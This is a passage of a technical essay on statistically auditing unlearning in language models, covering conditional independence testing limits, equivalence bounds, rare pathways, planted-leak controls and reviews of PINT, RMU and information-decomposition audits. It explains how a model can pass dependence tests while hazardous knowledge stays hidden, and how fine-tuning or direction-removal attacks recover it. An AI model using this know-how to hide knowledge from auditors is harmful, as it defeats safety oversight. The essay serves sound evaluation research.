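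In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) agrees that regulated systems can be expected to violate faithfulness often, and that the traditional defenses of faithfulness don't cover them. But Weinberger is less worried about the consequences, because models of a regulated system at different time scales can each represent its causal structure correctly.

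A developer who trains a model to reduce a dependence statistic is regulating it in a similar way. Some methods do this directly, such as PINT, which trains on HSIC. The running example shows what can happen. Let

$$Y = C + bR - sS + e_Y,$$

and suppose training starts at $b = 0.5$ and $s = 0$, with a penalty equal to the square of the covariance between R and Y given C. That covariance is $0.5904(b - s)$. Lowering $b$ removes the route, while raising $s$ cancels it, and both reduce the penalty at the same rate. Gradient descent, which changes each strength in proportion to how much it affects the penalty, would therefore stop at $b = s = 0.25$. The covariance is now zero, but half of the route remains, and deleting S would bring the covariance back to 0.15.

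With nine components like S, all starting at zero, $b$ would fall only to 0.45, so 90% of the route would remain. In a large network, far more components might be able to cancel a signal than to carry it. The argument from rarity then counts against the auditor concluding that the route is gone, because every point on the line $b = s$ passes the test, but the route is gone only at $b = s = 0$.

In real training, developers often use weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero and would gradually favor removal. Training on the retain set could favor cancellation, because the model may need R for harmless subjects. A penalty that measures nonlinear dependence would catch some dependence that a covariance penalty misses, but in this example a Gaussian HSIC between R and the part of Y that C doesn't explain would also be zero once the two routes canceled.

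The sea slugs' pumps keep working, so the balance returns after a disturbance. In a network, training stops once the weights are final, and after that only any compensation the network has learned can maintain the balance. Andersen's slug biologist might also not know what to disturb, but an auditor has the network's full wiring and can delete components one after another to see whether the dependence comes back.

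The argument is largely untested on neural networks. Andersen's evidence is biological, and the graphs that Uhler and colleagues simulated had random connection strengths. The experiments on compensation and opposing layers used models trained without a penalty on dependence. The closest evidence is probably the chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, in which subtracting an average difference worsened the leak within groups. But that correction was a fixed formula, so the result doesn't show what gradient descent would do. A direct test would take a small network with a known second route, train it until the dependence statistic reached zero, and then delete the other components one at a time to find out whether training had removed the route or only offset its effect.

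## Can a finite set of test prompts establish independence?

The examples so far used exact covariances, but an auditor has to estimate them from a limited number of prompts. The usual test starts from the null hypothesis that two quantities are independent and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely under that hypothesis. Auditors typically accept a 5% rate of false alarms. If the test doesn't reject independence, the quantities may still be dependent.

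Suppose a component in the remainder has a correlation of 0.1 with the correct answer. With 100 prompts, a standard test would miss this leak 83% of the time, and it would find nothing 95% of the time if the correlation were zero. A clean result is almost as likely with the leak as without it, so it should barely change the auditor's opinion. With the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the test would miss the leak only about 5% of the time, so a clean result would be good evidence against it. A clean result would still be poor evidence against a correlation of 0.02, which the test would miss 89% of the time.

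### The Shah and Peters theorem

For marginal dependence, more prompts solve the problem. Tests that compare a statistic with its values on shuffled answers, as the auditor does with HSIC, have the correct false-alarm rate for any distribution. With enough prompts, some of these tests detect every form of dependence.

The pathway claim requires conditional independence, which is much harder to test. In the earlier example, the auditor must test whether a component R in the remainder is independent of the answer Y given the designated module's activation C. Shuffling doesn't work here because it also destroys the legitimate association between R and Y that C explains.

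Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can do this in general if the variables are continuous. Suppose a test's false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ for every distribution in which R and Y are independent given C. Then for every distribution $Q$ in which they are dependent given C,

$$P_Q(\text{the test rejects independence}) \le \alpha.$$

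A test whose false-alarm rate never exceeds 5% detects a leak at most 5% of the time, however strong the leak is and however many prompts the auditor uses. This is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

The proof hides one variable inside another. It starts with a distribution in which R affects Y directly, then rounds R to a few digits and writes them far along the decimal expansion of C. If C is 0.417 and R is 0.83, the new C is 0.417000…00083. This changes C so little that the test gives nearly the same results as before. But the new C contains R, so R adds no information about Y once C is known, which makes R and Y conditionally independent given C. The test may report dependence on this altered distribution at most 5% of the time. Since it can't distinguish the altered distribution from the original, the same limit applies to the original. Much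 of the full proof deals with tests that might be sensitive to those late digits. Shah and Peters show that for any given test, at least one of many possible places to hide R works.

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example of the opposite error. In it, R and Y each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent noise with variance 1, so their correlation is 0.89. C explains the whole association, but it looks irrelevant to both variables unless an auditor knows to look at the thirtieth digit.

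Models usually store activations with only a few significant digits, so real activations don't have a thirtieth decimal place. The difficulty remains because a module's output may contain thousands of numbers, and small variations spread across them could play the same role as the late digits.

### Ways around the theorem

If the conditioning variable takes only a few values, the auditor can run an ordinary independence test within each group of prompts that share a value, then combine the results. This works for conditioning on a prompt's topic. Rounded activations also take a finite number of values, but each vector contains thousands of numbers, so every prompt would almost certainly be alone in its group.

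Testing is also possible if the auditor knows the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable. For example, the auditor could toss a coin for each WMDP question to decide whether to show the model the correct option or a wrong one. The correct option then appears with probability one half whatever the question, so the auditor can test if activations reveal whether the option shown is correct, given the question. This helps with the information claim but not the pathway claim, because the model computes C after seeing the option, and the coin toss doesn't tell the auditor how likely the option is to be correct given C.

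Otherwise, the auditor has to assume that the relationships are smooth. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) proved that conditional independence becomes testable if the distribution of either R or Y changes gradually enough as C changes. This assumption may be reasonable for many activations, but it is less plausible for a component that responds only above a sharp threshold.

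Even a test of whether an average is zero can't have a guaranteed false-alarm rate for all distributions with finite variance and still detect anything. Scientists who use t-tests rely on a weaker guarantee. For each distribution, the t-test's false-alarm rate approaches 5% as the sample grows, and the test eventually detects any nonzero average. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no test of conditional independence has even this weaker guarantee. Any test whose false-alarm rate settles at 5% or less will have almost no power against some dependent distributions, no matter how much data the auditor collects. Sutherland also constructed a test that eventually detects all dependence above a chosen threshold, but the number of prompts it needs depends on the distribution, which the auditor doesn't know.

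### The generalized covariance measure

Shah and Peters concluded that a test should depend on assumptions that the user can judge. They proposed the generalized covariance measure (GCM), which reduces the problem to prediction. The auditor uses any regression method to predict R from C, giving $\hat f(C)$, and another to predict Y from C, giving $\hat g(C)$. For each prompt $i$, the auditor multiplies the two prediction errors:

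$$w_i = \big(r_i - \hat f(c_i)\big)\big(y_i - \hat g(c_i)\big), \qquad T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar w}{s_w},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the products and $s_w$ is their standard deviation. If R and Y are independent given C, $T$ approximately follows a standard bell curve, so an absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

This requires the product of the two regressions' errors to shrink faster than $1/n$, where each error is the average squared difference between the fitted prediction and the best possible one. If some milder conditions also hold, it is enough for each error to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,273 questions, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.028, so for variables with variance 1 each error should be well below 0.03. The products $w_i$ must also have a finite, nonzero variance. This condition fails if C determines R completely, as it would if the auditor conditioned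 on the full residual stream just before R.

Dividing by $s_w$ guards against false alarms when R and Y both vary more on some prompts than on others. In an example from Shah and Peters, $R = CN_1$ and $Y = CN_2$, where C, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. R and Y are independent given C, but an ordinary partial correlation test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 26% of the time in large samples, because the products vary more than the test assumes. With enough prompts, HSIC applied to the prediction errors would almost always raise a false alarm, because both errors tend to be large in magnitude when C is, which makes them dependent.

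The GCM detects only an average covariance. If R raises the score of the correct answer when C is high and lowers it equally when C is low, the average may be zero. A weighted version can detect this dependence by weighting values of C differently. The GCM also can't correct for a crude summary of the module's output, because R and Y really are dependent given that summary.

He, Pogodin and colleagues doubt that hidden digits explain why conditional independence tests so often fail in practice. They studied a kernel test called KCI, of which the GCM is nearly a special case, and traced its false alarms to errors in the regressions. They proved that if the auditor knew the exact regressions, a valid test with real power would exist. They also found that choosing a better kernel for the conditioning variable made the test more sensitive but tended to increase false alarms. Experiments in *Sequential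 Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. All the methods kept false alarms under control when given the true conditional distributions, but most struggled on the harder problems when they had to learn those distributions from data.

Bias from imperfect regressions is a problem even if a safety audit can tolerate false alarms, because the bias can have either sign and can therefore also hide a real leak.

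### Why no fixed number of prompts is enough

Even with perfect independence tests, an auditor wouldn't know how many prompts are enough for a causal conclusion. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each possible distribution, it avoids the wrong conclusion once the sample is large enough. It is uniformly consistent if one sample size works for all distributions with an effect of at least a given size. An auditor needs a uniformly consistent method to say in advance that 20,000 prompts are enough.

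In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved that uniform consistency is unattainable if there may be unrecorded common causes, even under the Markov condition and faithfulness. In their example, a common cause Z affects X with strength 0.9 and Y with strength −0.8, and X affects Y with strength 0.72. If all three variables have variance 1, the covariance of X and Y is $0.72 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0$. Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation but allows an effect of 0.73, which leaves a correlation of 0.01. Detecting that correlation 80% of the time takes about 78,500 observations. However large the sample, some effect even closer to 0.72 would usually go undetected. Strong faithfulness excludes these near-cancellations only by assumption.

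An auditor of a language model can record every activation, so there are no hidden common causes inside the network. Robins and colleagues showed that uniformly consistent tests exist if the analyst observes the common causes and they take a fixed, finite number of values. If the common causes are continuous or have very many possible values, the guarantee requires assuming smoothness. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) restored uniform consistency by assuming a stronger version of faithfulness, which limits how nearly effects can cancel among three connected variables. Randomized experiments don't need this assumption, because randomizing X removes Z's influence on X.

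### Bounding the dependence

An auditor can avoid treating a failure to reject independence as evidence for it by reversing the hypotheses. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the dependence is at least as large as some bound, and the auditor concludes that it is smaller only if the test rejects this null. Having too few prompts then makes isolation harder to establish. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) recommends a similar reversal when learning causal graphs, so that the analyst controls the probability of wrongly removing an edge.

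For a correlation, the auditor tests separately whether it is below $+\delta$ and above $-\delta$, each at the 5% level, and needs both tests to succeed. With roughly Gaussian variables and $k$ variables held fixed, the number of prompts required is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{\delta}\right)^2 + k + 3.$$

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level, and the 1.282 gives an 80% chance of success if the true correlation is zero. A bound of 0.02 then requires about 21,400 independent prompts, plus one for each variable conditioned on. That is nearly six times the size of WMDP. If the true correlation is 0.01, the requirement rises to about 62,000.

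With only the 1,273 biology questions, the auditor could expect to establish a bound no tighter than about 0.08. Conditioning on 1,000 activations would loosen it to 0.18, because it would leave only about 270 prompts' worth of information. Kocaoglu, in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Small Conditioning Sets*, identifies this loss of power as a general weakness of algorithms such as PC and proposes limiting the number of variables they condition on.

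The Shah and Peters theorem doesn't apply to an equivalence test for a partial correlation, because the test bounds a single number. It doesn't bound other forms of dependence, so a leak in the size of an activation could pass the test. The auditor could run further equivalence tests on squared activations or a probe's outputs, each of which would bound one more form of dependence.

### Pathways that rarely activate

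A large effect on a few prompts can also produce only a small correlation. Suppose a pathway through the remainder activates on one prompt in 10,000 and then raises the score of the correct answer by a full standard deviation. If F is 1 when the pathway is active and 0 otherwise, its variance is about 0.0001 and its standard deviation is about 0.01. The covariance of F with the score, measured in standard deviations, is about 0.0001, so the correlation is about $0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$. The auditor who used 21,400 prompts to establish a bound of 0.02 would approve this model.

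In general, a pathway that activates on a fraction $p$ of prompts and moves the answer by $d$ standard deviations produces a correlation of about $d\sqrt{p}$, provided $p$ is small and $d$ isn't too large. The bound therefore limits a combination of strength and frequency:

| Bound on the correlation | Independent prompts needed | How often a pathway worth one standard deviation could activate |
|---|---|---|
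| 0.10 | 850 | 1 prompt in 100 |
| 0.05 | 3,400 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.02 | 21,400 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 85,600 | 1 in 10,000 |

The auditor often wouldn't observe the pathway at all. It has an 88% chance of never activating on 1,273 prompts, and a 12% chance of never activating on 21,400. McAllester and Stratos (2018) use a general version of this point in their proofs in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. An event with probability $1/N$ is absent from $N$ samples at least a quarter of the time, and more than a third of the time for large $N$. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the pathway activate even once. One activation would also be easy to overlook, because a shift of one standard deviation is well within the normal variation between prompts.

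Testing regions of the prompt space separately can help. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) reports experiments in which tests that gave a verdict for each region missed fewer differences than a single overall test when the differences were confined to rarely sampled regions. But each region needs enough prompts, and the auditor still has to sample the region where the difference lies.

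### Many components and few prompts

An auditor who tests all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B at the 5% level should expect about 51 false alarms even if none of the heads leaks. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,273 prompts, this raises the smallest correlation that each test can detect 80% of the time from 0.08 to 0.14. The correction therefore makes an auditor more likely to miss leaks, although it suits a scientist who wants to avoid false discoveries.

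Shah and Peters offer a less conservative correction for the GCM. They take the largest absolute value of $T$ across all pairs of variables and compare it with the largest value that chance would produce, allowing for correlations among the products. The correction works well when only a few components leak.

With multiple equivalence tests, the 5% error rate needs no correction if the auditor declares the remainder isolated only when every head passes, because a leaking head would have to pass its own test. But a perfectly isolated model could easily fail at least one test. To give such a model at least an 80% chance of passing all 1,024 tests with a bound of 0.02, the auditor would need about 72,000 prompts instead of 21,400.

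Partial correlations are harder to estimate because 1,273 questions are too few to invert the covariance matrix of the residual stream's 4,096 numbers. A regression with 4,096 predictors can fit 1,273 answers perfectly, even if the predictors are pure noise, which leaves no prediction errors to correlate.

Statisticians deal with this by penalizing large coefficients. One such method, the lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and Shah and Peters note that it can meet the GCM's requirements if the true relationships are linear and only a few predictors matter. The second assumption is doubtful in a densely connected network. A zero in a penalized precision matrix may also mean the connection was too weak to overcome the penalty. Lin and colleagues cite a guarantee for the PC algorithm in this setting that covers only partial correlations larger than about $\sqrt{q \log(p)/n}$, where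 $p$ is the number of variables and $q$ is the largest number of connections any of them has. With 4,096 variables, 1,273 questions and at most ten connections per variable, this threshold is 0.26, ignoring constants, compared with 0.03 for a small, fixed number of variables.

It is tempting to get a larger sample by counting tokens instead of prompts, but tokens from the same document share a subject, an author and a style. Suppose an auditor records 1,000 tokens from each of 100 documents, and the products $w_i$ for two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is

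$$\frac{100 \times 1{,}000}{1 + 999 \times 0.1} \approx 990,$$

and longer documents could never raise it above 1,000. An auditor who treated the 100,000 tokens as independent would report a margin of error about ten times too small, and might declare a bound of 0.02 on evidence that supports only about 0.09. Rephrasing each biology question 17 times to reach 21,400 prompts would cause the same problem. The auditor should treat each document, or each set of rephrased questions, as a single unit when calculating the margin of error.

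### Lower bounds on mutual information

An upper bound on mutual information close to zero would be very strong evidence for the information claim, but popular estimators provide lower bounds. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator), for example, trains a neural network to give high scores to real pairs of activations and answers and low scores to shuffled pairs. The better the network separates them, the higher the estimate. A reliable lower bound well above zero shows that the activations leak information about the answers, but a bound close to zero could mean either that there is no leak or that the network failed to detect it.

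McAllester and Stratos proved that if a method gives a valid lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence for every distribution, then the bound it computes from $N$ samples will almost always be at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For 1,273 prompts, this limit is about 28 bits, which is too low if the auditor compares two large activation vectors that might share hundreds of bits, but high enough for a four-option answer, which contains at most 2 bits. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

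For such answers, the test data give no upper bound on how much information the activations carry about them. If no activation vector occurs twice, the data are consistent with the vector completely determining the answer. McAllester and Stratos propose an alternative estimator that can measure large amounts of information more accurately, but its estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound.

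The auditor could sort activations into a limited number of groups, so that values repeat. According to *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014), if two variables can each take $S$ values, a consistent estimate needs on the order of $S^2/\ln S$ samples. For 1,000 values, that is about 145,000. The result would apply only to the groups, because sorting discards the differences between activations in the same group.

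### The choice of prompts

All these guarantees assume that the test prompts are a random sample from some population, and they apply only to that population. A bound established on WMDP questions covers English multiple-choice questions written by similar experts, but not requests for written protocols, questions in other languages, or long conversations that supply part of the answer.

This limitation is especially serious because the people an auditor worries about choose their own prompts. The rare pathway above has a correlation of 0.01 with the answer on the auditor's prompts, but the correlation would be 0.45 on a set where half the prompts activate it. Someone who found one phrasing that worked could use it every time. More prompts of the original kind would make the auditor's estimate more precise but no more relevant to that person's prompts. The auditor would probably do better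 to test several deliberately different populations of prompts and report a bound for each.

### Planting a known leak

Laboratories check a negative result by running the same test on a sample known to contain the substance, called a positive control. An auditor can do the same by planting a leak. The simplest method is to take the recorded activations of a component in the remainder and add

$$x_i' = x_i + \kappa s_i v,$$

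where $s_i$ is +1 if the option shown is correct and −1 if it is wrong, $v$ is a random direction, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The auditor chooses $\kappa$ to give a particular correlation with the answer along $v$, runs the whole analysis, and repeats this with many random directions. The share of planted leaks that the analysis finds is its power, measured without relying on a formula.

With one prompt per biology question, a simple correlation test along a known direction should find a leak of 0.1 about 95% of the time, but a leak of 0.05 only 43% of the time. An analysis that has to search for the direction will do worse. If it finds few of the planted leaks at 0.1, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence that the model has no leak. The auditor should plant the leak before any step that summarizes or compresses the activations, because those steps may remove it. Shuffling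 the answers provides a negative control, which should produce false alarms about 5% of the time.

The planted leaks should vary in form so that the auditor learns which kinds a test misses before relying on it. An auditor could put the signal in the size of an activation, split it between two components so that neither reveals it alone, or add it to only 1% of prompts. A linear test will miss the first two completely.

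Leaks added by hand may still be easier to find than those that training produces. A more realistic control would train the remainder on invented facts, such as the properties of a fictional toxin, and check whether the analysis detects them. Researchers have tested unlearning in a similar way, by adding known Gaussian noise to training examples and checking whether the model still reflects it after unlearning. The auditor could vary how much the model learns, measure its knowledge with ordinary questions, and find the lowest level that the dependence test reliably detects. If the test misses invented facts that the model can recite, it can't support a claim that hazardous knowledge is absent.

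## What have dependence tests shown about unlearned models?

Three studies from 2026 apply dependence measures to unlearned models. They compare the activations with the next word of a forgotten text, with a label for whether a text was in the forget set, or with the activations that other inputs produce. None of them uses the correct answers to hazardous questions, which are what the information claim is about. All three also treat the network as a whole and don't try to locate knowledge in a component.

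### Making the last layer independent of the next token

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, use HSIC to train a model as well as to examine it. Before a language model chooses a token, its last layer produces a vector $Z$ that represents the text so far. If $X$ is the token that actually comes next, a model can recite a passage only if $Z$ carries information about $X$. Their method, PINT (Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token), fine-tunes the model to reduce

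$$\lambda\,\widehat{\text{HSIC}}(Z,X) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The first term is computed on the forget set and is high when positions with the same next token have similar vectors. The second is the average squared change in the last layer's vectors on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model forgets.

The kernel's bandwidth matters as much here as in an audit. PINT bases it on the median distance between vectors, which gave about 100 on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. With a fixed bandwidth of 10 or less, almost every pair of vectors counted as dissimilar, HSIC stayed within 15% of its starting value, and the model forgot almost nothing. Replacing the Gaussian kernel with any of three alternatives made little difference.

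RMU achieves independence more crudely, since vectors that have all reached the same fixed point can't depend on anything. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that, for vectors at the same layer,

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}(Z,X) \le \frac{d\,\hat p_{\max}}{\sigma^2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}},$$

where $d$ is the number of activations in each vector, $\hat p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common token, $\sigma$ is the bandwidth, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}$ is the average squared distance from the fixed point, per activation. A low RMU loss therefore guarantees a low HSIC. The reverse isn't true, because PINT lets the vectors differ as long as the differences are unrelated to the next token.

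This freedom helps when harmless knowledge is closely related to the knowledge a developer wants to remove. The researchers trained a small Llama model on facts about 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors, and then used RMU and PINT to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them. Both methods brought accuracy on those occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. RMU also lowered accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. Tuning RMU over different layers and settings didn't close the gap.

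The test was favorable because every combination of occupation and major belonged to the same number of people, so neither predicted the other. This avoids the conflict that He and colleagues found between chest tubes and collapsed lungs. Hazardous virology is unlikely to separate so cleanly from the rest of biology.

### A bound on recitation

Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that HSIC limits exact memorization (EM), the share of tokens in the forget set that the model predicts correctly when it has the true text up to that point. Some correct predictions require no memory of the text, because words like "was" and "a" are common. They therefore subtract a baseline, $\text{EM}_\perp$, which is how often the model's predictions would match tokens drawn at random from the forget set. On TOFU the baseline is about 1%. The theorem is

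$$\text{EM} - \text{EM}_\perp \le C_\theta\,\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(Z,X)}.$$

The proof starts with a function of $Z$ and $X$ that is 1 if the model's prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of this function over the real pairs is EM, and its average when $X$ is drawn independently of $Z$ is $\text{EM}_\perp$. HSIC is the squared distance between these two populations of pairs in the kernel's feature space. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two averages can differ by at most that distance times the function's norm, which is large if the function changes sharply over short distances. Parts of the function that depend only on $Z$ or only on $X$ have the same average in both populations, so the proof removes them, and $C_\theta$ is the smallest norm the function can have after such parts are removed.

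$C_\theta$ depends on the model and can cancel the effect of a low HSIC on the bound. Suppose the last layer has a single activation, which is +1 before one token and −1 before another, and the two tokens are equally common. With a bandwidth of 1, HSIC is 0.216 and $C_\theta$ is 1.08, so the bound is 0.5. This equals the true gap, since the model is always right and the baseline is one half. Multiplying the activation by 0.01 lowers HSIC to 0.00005, but the activation's sign still identifies the token. The model's predictions now change over a much shorter distance, so $C_\theta$ rises to 71 and the bound stays at 0.5. Training on HSIC with a fixed bandwidth, as PINT does, could in principle shrink the vectors instead of removing information from them.

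This doesn't seem to have happened. Shkabrii and colleagues calculated both factors for models with up to 7 billion parameters, and their product was below its starting value at every forgetting strength on every benchmark they checked. An auditor who uses HSIC should do the same calculation, because HSIC alone would also have fallen in the shrinking example.

The bound is exact for the tokens in the forget set, so it doesn't have the sampling error that affects estimates from test prompts. But it covers only the continuation of those texts in their original wording, and doesn't limit how well the model can answer questions about them. In an experiment with 889 BBC news articles, PINT matched a model retrained without the articles on how much of their text it could reproduce, and kept 91% of its utility, measured as its score on questions about other articles. Every method lost at least a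 third of its utility before it did as badly as the retrained model on questions about the facts in the forgotten articles.

The bound also applies only to the model's own final step. An attacker who trains a new classifier on the same vectors can use a function with a larger norm, like the one that reads the shrunken activation.

### PINT and hazardous knowledge

PINT lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to guessing, and lowered its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. This is good evidence for the removal claim under the benchmark's standard prompts. The evidence is behavioral, so it would be equally strong if the developer had never calculated HSIC.

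The drop probably came from PINT disrupting the model's handling of the whole subject rather than deleting the answers one by one. Its forget set was the collection of GitHub passages that accompanies the benchmark, and *SHRED* found that this collection lacks many of the answers. In the WMDP comparison on Zephyr-7B, PINT changed only some of the MLP weights in the same three layers as RMU, so facts stored elsewhere would still be there.

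The paper compares PINT with six other methods on eight benchmarks, using about 2,400 combinations of settings. For each method, the researchers plotted the best utility it achieved at each level of forgetting and measured the area under the curve, where 1 means complete forgetting with no loss of utility. PINT averaged 0.95, and the best of the other methods averaged 0.90. At moderate strength, PINT often replaced a forgotten fact with a plausible but false one. For example, one fictional author's parents were originally a florist and a game developer, but the model's output after unlearning described them as an actor and a professor of literature. At high strength, the output was mostly empty answers.

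The study's closest test of the information claim used linear probes on TOFU. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the next token on the retain set, applied it to the forget set, and used the result from the layer where it did best. The probe recovered fewer forgotten tokens from the activations of models unlearned with PINT than with any other method. The researchers describe this as a realistic attack, since an attacker may have ordinary data but not the forgotten data. The test is too lenient for an audit, because unlearning might leave the information in place but encode it differently from the retained texts, and a probe trained only on retained texts would then miss it. Training the probe on part of the forget set and testing it on the rest would be stricter.

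Shkabrii and colleagues don't report fine-tuning an unlearned model to see whether the knowledge returns, so the durability claim is untested. RMU gives some reason to doubt the claim, because it also reduces HSIC at the layer it changes, yet Jin and colleagues largely reversed its effect by fine-tuning. A more complete removal than RMU's might last longer. Shkabrii and colleagues caution that passing current benchmarks doesn't prove the information can never be recovered.

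### Detecting planted noise

PINT had its largest advantage in a test with a known planted trace. Earlier researchers had trained a 2.7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch and, in about half of the training batches, added a fresh vector of Gaussian noise to the input of one sequence. They called these vectors Gaussian poisons. To look for the trace of a noise vector $\xi$, the tester gives the model the clean sequence and calculates $\nabla$, the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the input. The test statistic is

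$$I = -\frac{\langle \nabla, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\|},$$

where $\varepsilon = 0.075$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never encountered $\xi$, $I$ follows a standard bell curve. If the model trained on $\xi$, $I$ tends to be positive, which means that adding the noise back would slightly reduce the model's error on that sequence.

This test has two advantages over most audits of unlearning. The tester knows exactly what result to expect from a model that never saw the noise, so they don't need to retrain one. And because the noise is random, the subject of the text can't produce a false trace.

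Shkabrii and colleagues unlearned 48 of these sequences, all from the last tenth of training, where the traces are strongest. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, measured by how well it predicts other text. The best other method kept 63%.

"Undetectable" is a fairly loose standard with 48 sequences. The detectability score is 0 if real noise vectors are indistinguishable from fresh ones and 1 if they always rank higher. For a model with no trace, chance could move the score by up to about 0.16 in either direction. A measured score of 0 is therefore compatible with real noise ranking above fresh noise 58% of the time. The researchers also checked each run every 25 training steps and reported the best trade-offs, which favors checkpoints that scored low by luck. They chose the other methods' checkpoints the same way, so this doesn't explain PINT's lead.

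A trace of particular training examples is different from knowledge of a subject. A model could lose every trace of one paper about a virus and still contain the same information from other papers. The test also uses the 48 sequences that PINT trained on, so PINT may have scrambled the gradient on those sequences without removing what the model learned from them. The result therefore doesn't establish any of the four claims, but it does show that PINT can remove a trace that other methods remove only by doing much more damage.

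### Information shared with the original model

An audit can also test whether a model's activations reveal that a text belonged to the forget set. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearned texts remained detectable with very high confidence. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, try to measure how much unlearning reduces this information.

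Let $Y$ be 1 for texts in the forget set and 0 for others, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations that a text produces in the original and unlearned models. A method called partial information decomposition divides what $B$ and $U$ together reveal about $Y$ into four parts: information found only in $B$, information found only in $U$, information found in both, and information available only by combining them. Goel and colleagues count the part found only in $B$ as removed and the part found in both as residual. By definition,

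$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{removed}} + I_{\text{residual}}.$$

To estimate the residual part, they train two linear probes to predict $Y$, one on each model's final-layer activations, and penalize the probes for disagreeing:

$$\min_{f_1,f_2}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\big] + \beta\, D(f_1,f_2).$$

Here $H_f$ is a probe's cross-entropy loss, $D$ is the average difference between the two probes' predictions, and a large $\beta$ forces the predictions to agree. The residual information is the uncertainty about $Y$ without any activations, minus the average loss of the two probes. It is a form of usable information for linear predictors.

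For a question about one author in the forget set, the probe on the original model gave a 95% probability that the question came from that set, and the probe on the unlearned model gave 17%. This suggests that unlearning removed the information about that author. For a question about another author in the set, the probabilities were 92% and 85%, which suggests that the information about that author remained.

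The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set badly, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. NPO and SimNPO are more stable ways of making the forget-set text less probable.

| Method | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 |
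| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | – | 0.002 |

If the two kinds of text are equally common, 0.41 bits corresponds to a probe that is right about 86% of the time and equally confident in each prediction. For 0.08 bits the accuracy is about 67%, and for 0.002 bits it is 53%.

Dependence tests ranked the unlearning methods in the same order in Gemma and Qwen models. A standard measure of how closely a model's outputs match those of a retrained model ranked them differently. In Gemma, for example, RMU scored 0.56 on that measure and NPO scored 0.73, but 0.07 bits of dependence remained after RMU and 0.23 bits after NPO.

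The amounts are less reliable than the ranking. The removed and residual parts should add up to the same total for every method, because the total depends only on the original model. For Llama, the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU, so at least some of the estimates must be far off.

A more basic concern is that membership in the forget set, like a topic, is a property of the text, so a probe could recognize the forgotten authors' names even in a model that never trained on them. The retrained model's score of 0.002 bits, which was equally low in the other two families, suggests that this didn't happen, but it is hard to reconcile with the other results. The original model trained on both the forgotten and the retained authors, and the same procedure generated both groups. If the retained authors supplied the texts with $Y=0$, little except the authors'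 identities should distinguish the two groups in the original model's activations, and a probe on the retrained model could use identities too. Testing the probes only on authors they hadn't trained on would explain the retrained model's low score, but then the original model should also have scored low. Goel and colleagues don't report whether they divided the authors this way.

We might even expect the retrained model to score high, because it has seen only one of the two groups. A probe could identify the forgotten authors by how unfamiliar they are to the model. The estimator requires the two probes to make the same predictions but doesn't check whether they do so for the same reason, so it could count ignorance of the forget set as residual knowledge of it.

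Goel and colleagues also tested whether residual information predicts how well attacks recover the forgotten material. One attack fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes from its activations a direction associated with refusing to answer. The correlation with attack success, for Llama, Gemma and Qwen respectively, was:

| | Fine-tuning | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
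| Residual information | 0.60, 0.65, 0.71 | 0.45, 0.56, 0.51 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.41, 0.39, 0.51 | 0.24, 0.44, 0.38 |

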